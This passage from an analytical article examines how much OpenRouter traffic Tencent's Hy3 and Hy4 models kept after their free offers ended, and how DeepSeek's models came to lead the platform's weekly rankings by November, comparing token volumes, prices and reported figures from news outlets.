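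| | Hy3 preview | Finished Hy3 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily average at the end of the free period | 0.54T | 1.64T |
| Daily average in the first full paid week | 0.38T | 0.69T |
| Traffic that survived | 70% | 42% |
| Rank in the first full paid week | 1st | 3rd |
| Daily average in the second full paid week | 0.44T | 1.15T |
| Rank in the second full paid week | 2nd | 2nd |

The finished model kept more traffic, measured in tokens, than the preview did, but a smaller share of what it had handled while free. Stronger competition doesn't fully explain its lower rank, because if it had kept 70% of its free traffic, it would have processed about 8T tokens in the week of 27 July, more than V4 Flash's 7.22T.

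In the post behind freediver's thread, Woolf had argued that the preview's users must have found it valuable, because use didn't fall sharply when they had to pay. By the same reasoning, much of the July traffic had little value to the people who sent it. National Business Daily had warned during the offer that free traffic was not the same as lasting use.

Even the 42% may overstate how many lasting customers the July offer brought in. The preview already had paying customers in June, when it processed about 0.52T tokens a day, and they had good reason to switch to the better version. If they all did, they accounted for three quarters of the finished model's 0.69T, leaving 0.17T, or only about 10% of the free traffic. This is a rough lower estimate, since some of the preview's customers may have left before July or switched to other models.

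Use of Hy3 then jumped in August. On 5 August, the ranking checked by 界面新闻 showed 5.01T tokens over the previous seven days, the same as in the seven days before that. But 每日经济新闻 reported 8.05T for the full week of 3 August. The first two days of that week were probably still at about 0.7T each, so the other five must have averaged about 1.3T, nearly twice as much.

The free offer had ended two weeks earlier, so it probably didn't cause such a sudden jump. A large customer or a popular app may have switched to Hy3. By the week of 31 August, the model's volume had halved.

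### Why fewer users may have stayed in July

The simplest explanation is that Hy3 cost more than the preview had on OpenRouter, and developers who had used the preview knew the earlier price. V4 Flash was also still available, and its volume rose 18% in the week the free offer ended, so some of Hy3's users may have moved to it.

Free rivals are another possible reason, but the evidence is mixed. The volume of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest free model left in the top nine, fell from 3.06T to 2.34T in the week Hy3's offer ended. It should have risen if Hy3's free users were looking for another free model on OpenRouter. However, several free models, including Nemotron, were growing quickly by 5 August. Free models were also available outside OpenRouter. According to 界面新闻, the coding tool OpenCode processed 8T tokens with V4 Flash on 1 August, 5T of them free. Tencent also kept Hy3 free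 in its own office agent, WorkBuddy.

The new licence let companies in any country host Hy3, which should have helped the model. But in December OpenRouter still listed only one provider, so no hosts were competing there to lower the price. The licence may even have reduced the traffic that OpenRouter counts, since developers could run the model elsewhere.

OpenRouter had also grown. It processed 62.2T tokens in the last full free week in July, 2.4 times as many as in the week when the preview's free offer ended. A larger platform has more people who might try a free model, and many of them may never have meant to pay. In their first full paid weeks, the finished model had 8.5% of OpenRouter's traffic and the preview had 9.8%. The two models therefore differed less in their share of traffic after the free period than in how much free use came before.

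### Hy4 preview came first without a free offer

Tencent released a much larger model, Hy4 preview, on 28 August. It has 770 billion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. In the week of 31 August it took first place with 14.7 trillion tokens, 12.8% of OpenRouter's traffic. 每日经济新闻 reported that its usage rose 379% from the week before, but that week included only the model's first three days, so daily use roughly doubled.

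This traffic appears to have been paid. OpenRouter's list for that week marks MiniMax M3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra as free, but not Hy4 preview. Tencent offered the model free for two weeks, but only in WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy, and charged $0.834 per million input tokens for the API. As with Hy3 preview, use in Tencent's own products probably doesn't count towards the ranking.

Hy4 preview's listed price was almost 13 times that of Hy3 preview in May, but cached text cost $0.042, or 5% of the input price. OpenRouter's page for Hy4 preview shows that 92% to 94% of input came from the cache, so the average input price was about $0.10. If 98% of the tokens were input, as with Hy3 preview, the 14.7T tokens would have cost customers roughly $2 million. Hy3 preview's paid traffic had cost about $113,000 a week.

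Hy4 preview showed that a Tencent model could reach first place without being free on OpenRouter. But by then many of OpenRouter's users had already tried a Tencent model, partly because of the two earlier offers, so its success doesn't show how an unknown model would have done at full price in April.

Nor does a free offer guarantee first place. MiniMax M3 was free from 24 August to 6 September and reached only sixth.

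### The ranking in November

DeepSeek led the ranking again by late October. Its V4.1-Flash-1017 processed 33.6 trillion tokens in the week of 19 October, according to 快科技's *DeepSeek新模型暴增801%登頂！OpenRouter榜單中國AI包辦全球前五*. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) ranked that model first for the week of 16 November with 65 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash second with 15.4 trillion. OpenRouter's total that week was 210 trillion. Tencent's new Hy4 flash, released that Monday, came fourth with 10.2 trillion.

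The following week, OpenRouter's total rose to 252T and Hy4 flash moved up to second with 26.6T, according to *中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%，是美国的11.9倍* (宋, 2026). The article gives the model's growth as 47%, which would put it at 18.1T the week before. That can't be right, because the six Chinese models in the earlier week's top nine had 111.16T between them, and the three ahead of Hy4 flash had 92.6T. If Hy4 flash had 18.1T, less than 0.5T would be left for the other two. The 10.2T figure fits, so the model's volume rose by about 160%.

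Tencent charged 0.5 yuan per million input tokens for Hy4 flash and 0.02 yuan per million cached ones. DeepSeek had set the same cached price for V4 Flash in spring.

V4.1-Flash-1017 alone processed 100T tokens in the week of 23 November, almost 40% of OpenRouter's traffic. The tenth most used model that week processed about 4.3T tokens, more than Hy3 preview did in any week of its spring run. However, 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* that seven of the ten highest-earning models for writing code, which accounted for 16.2% of all spending on the platform, were not Chinese.
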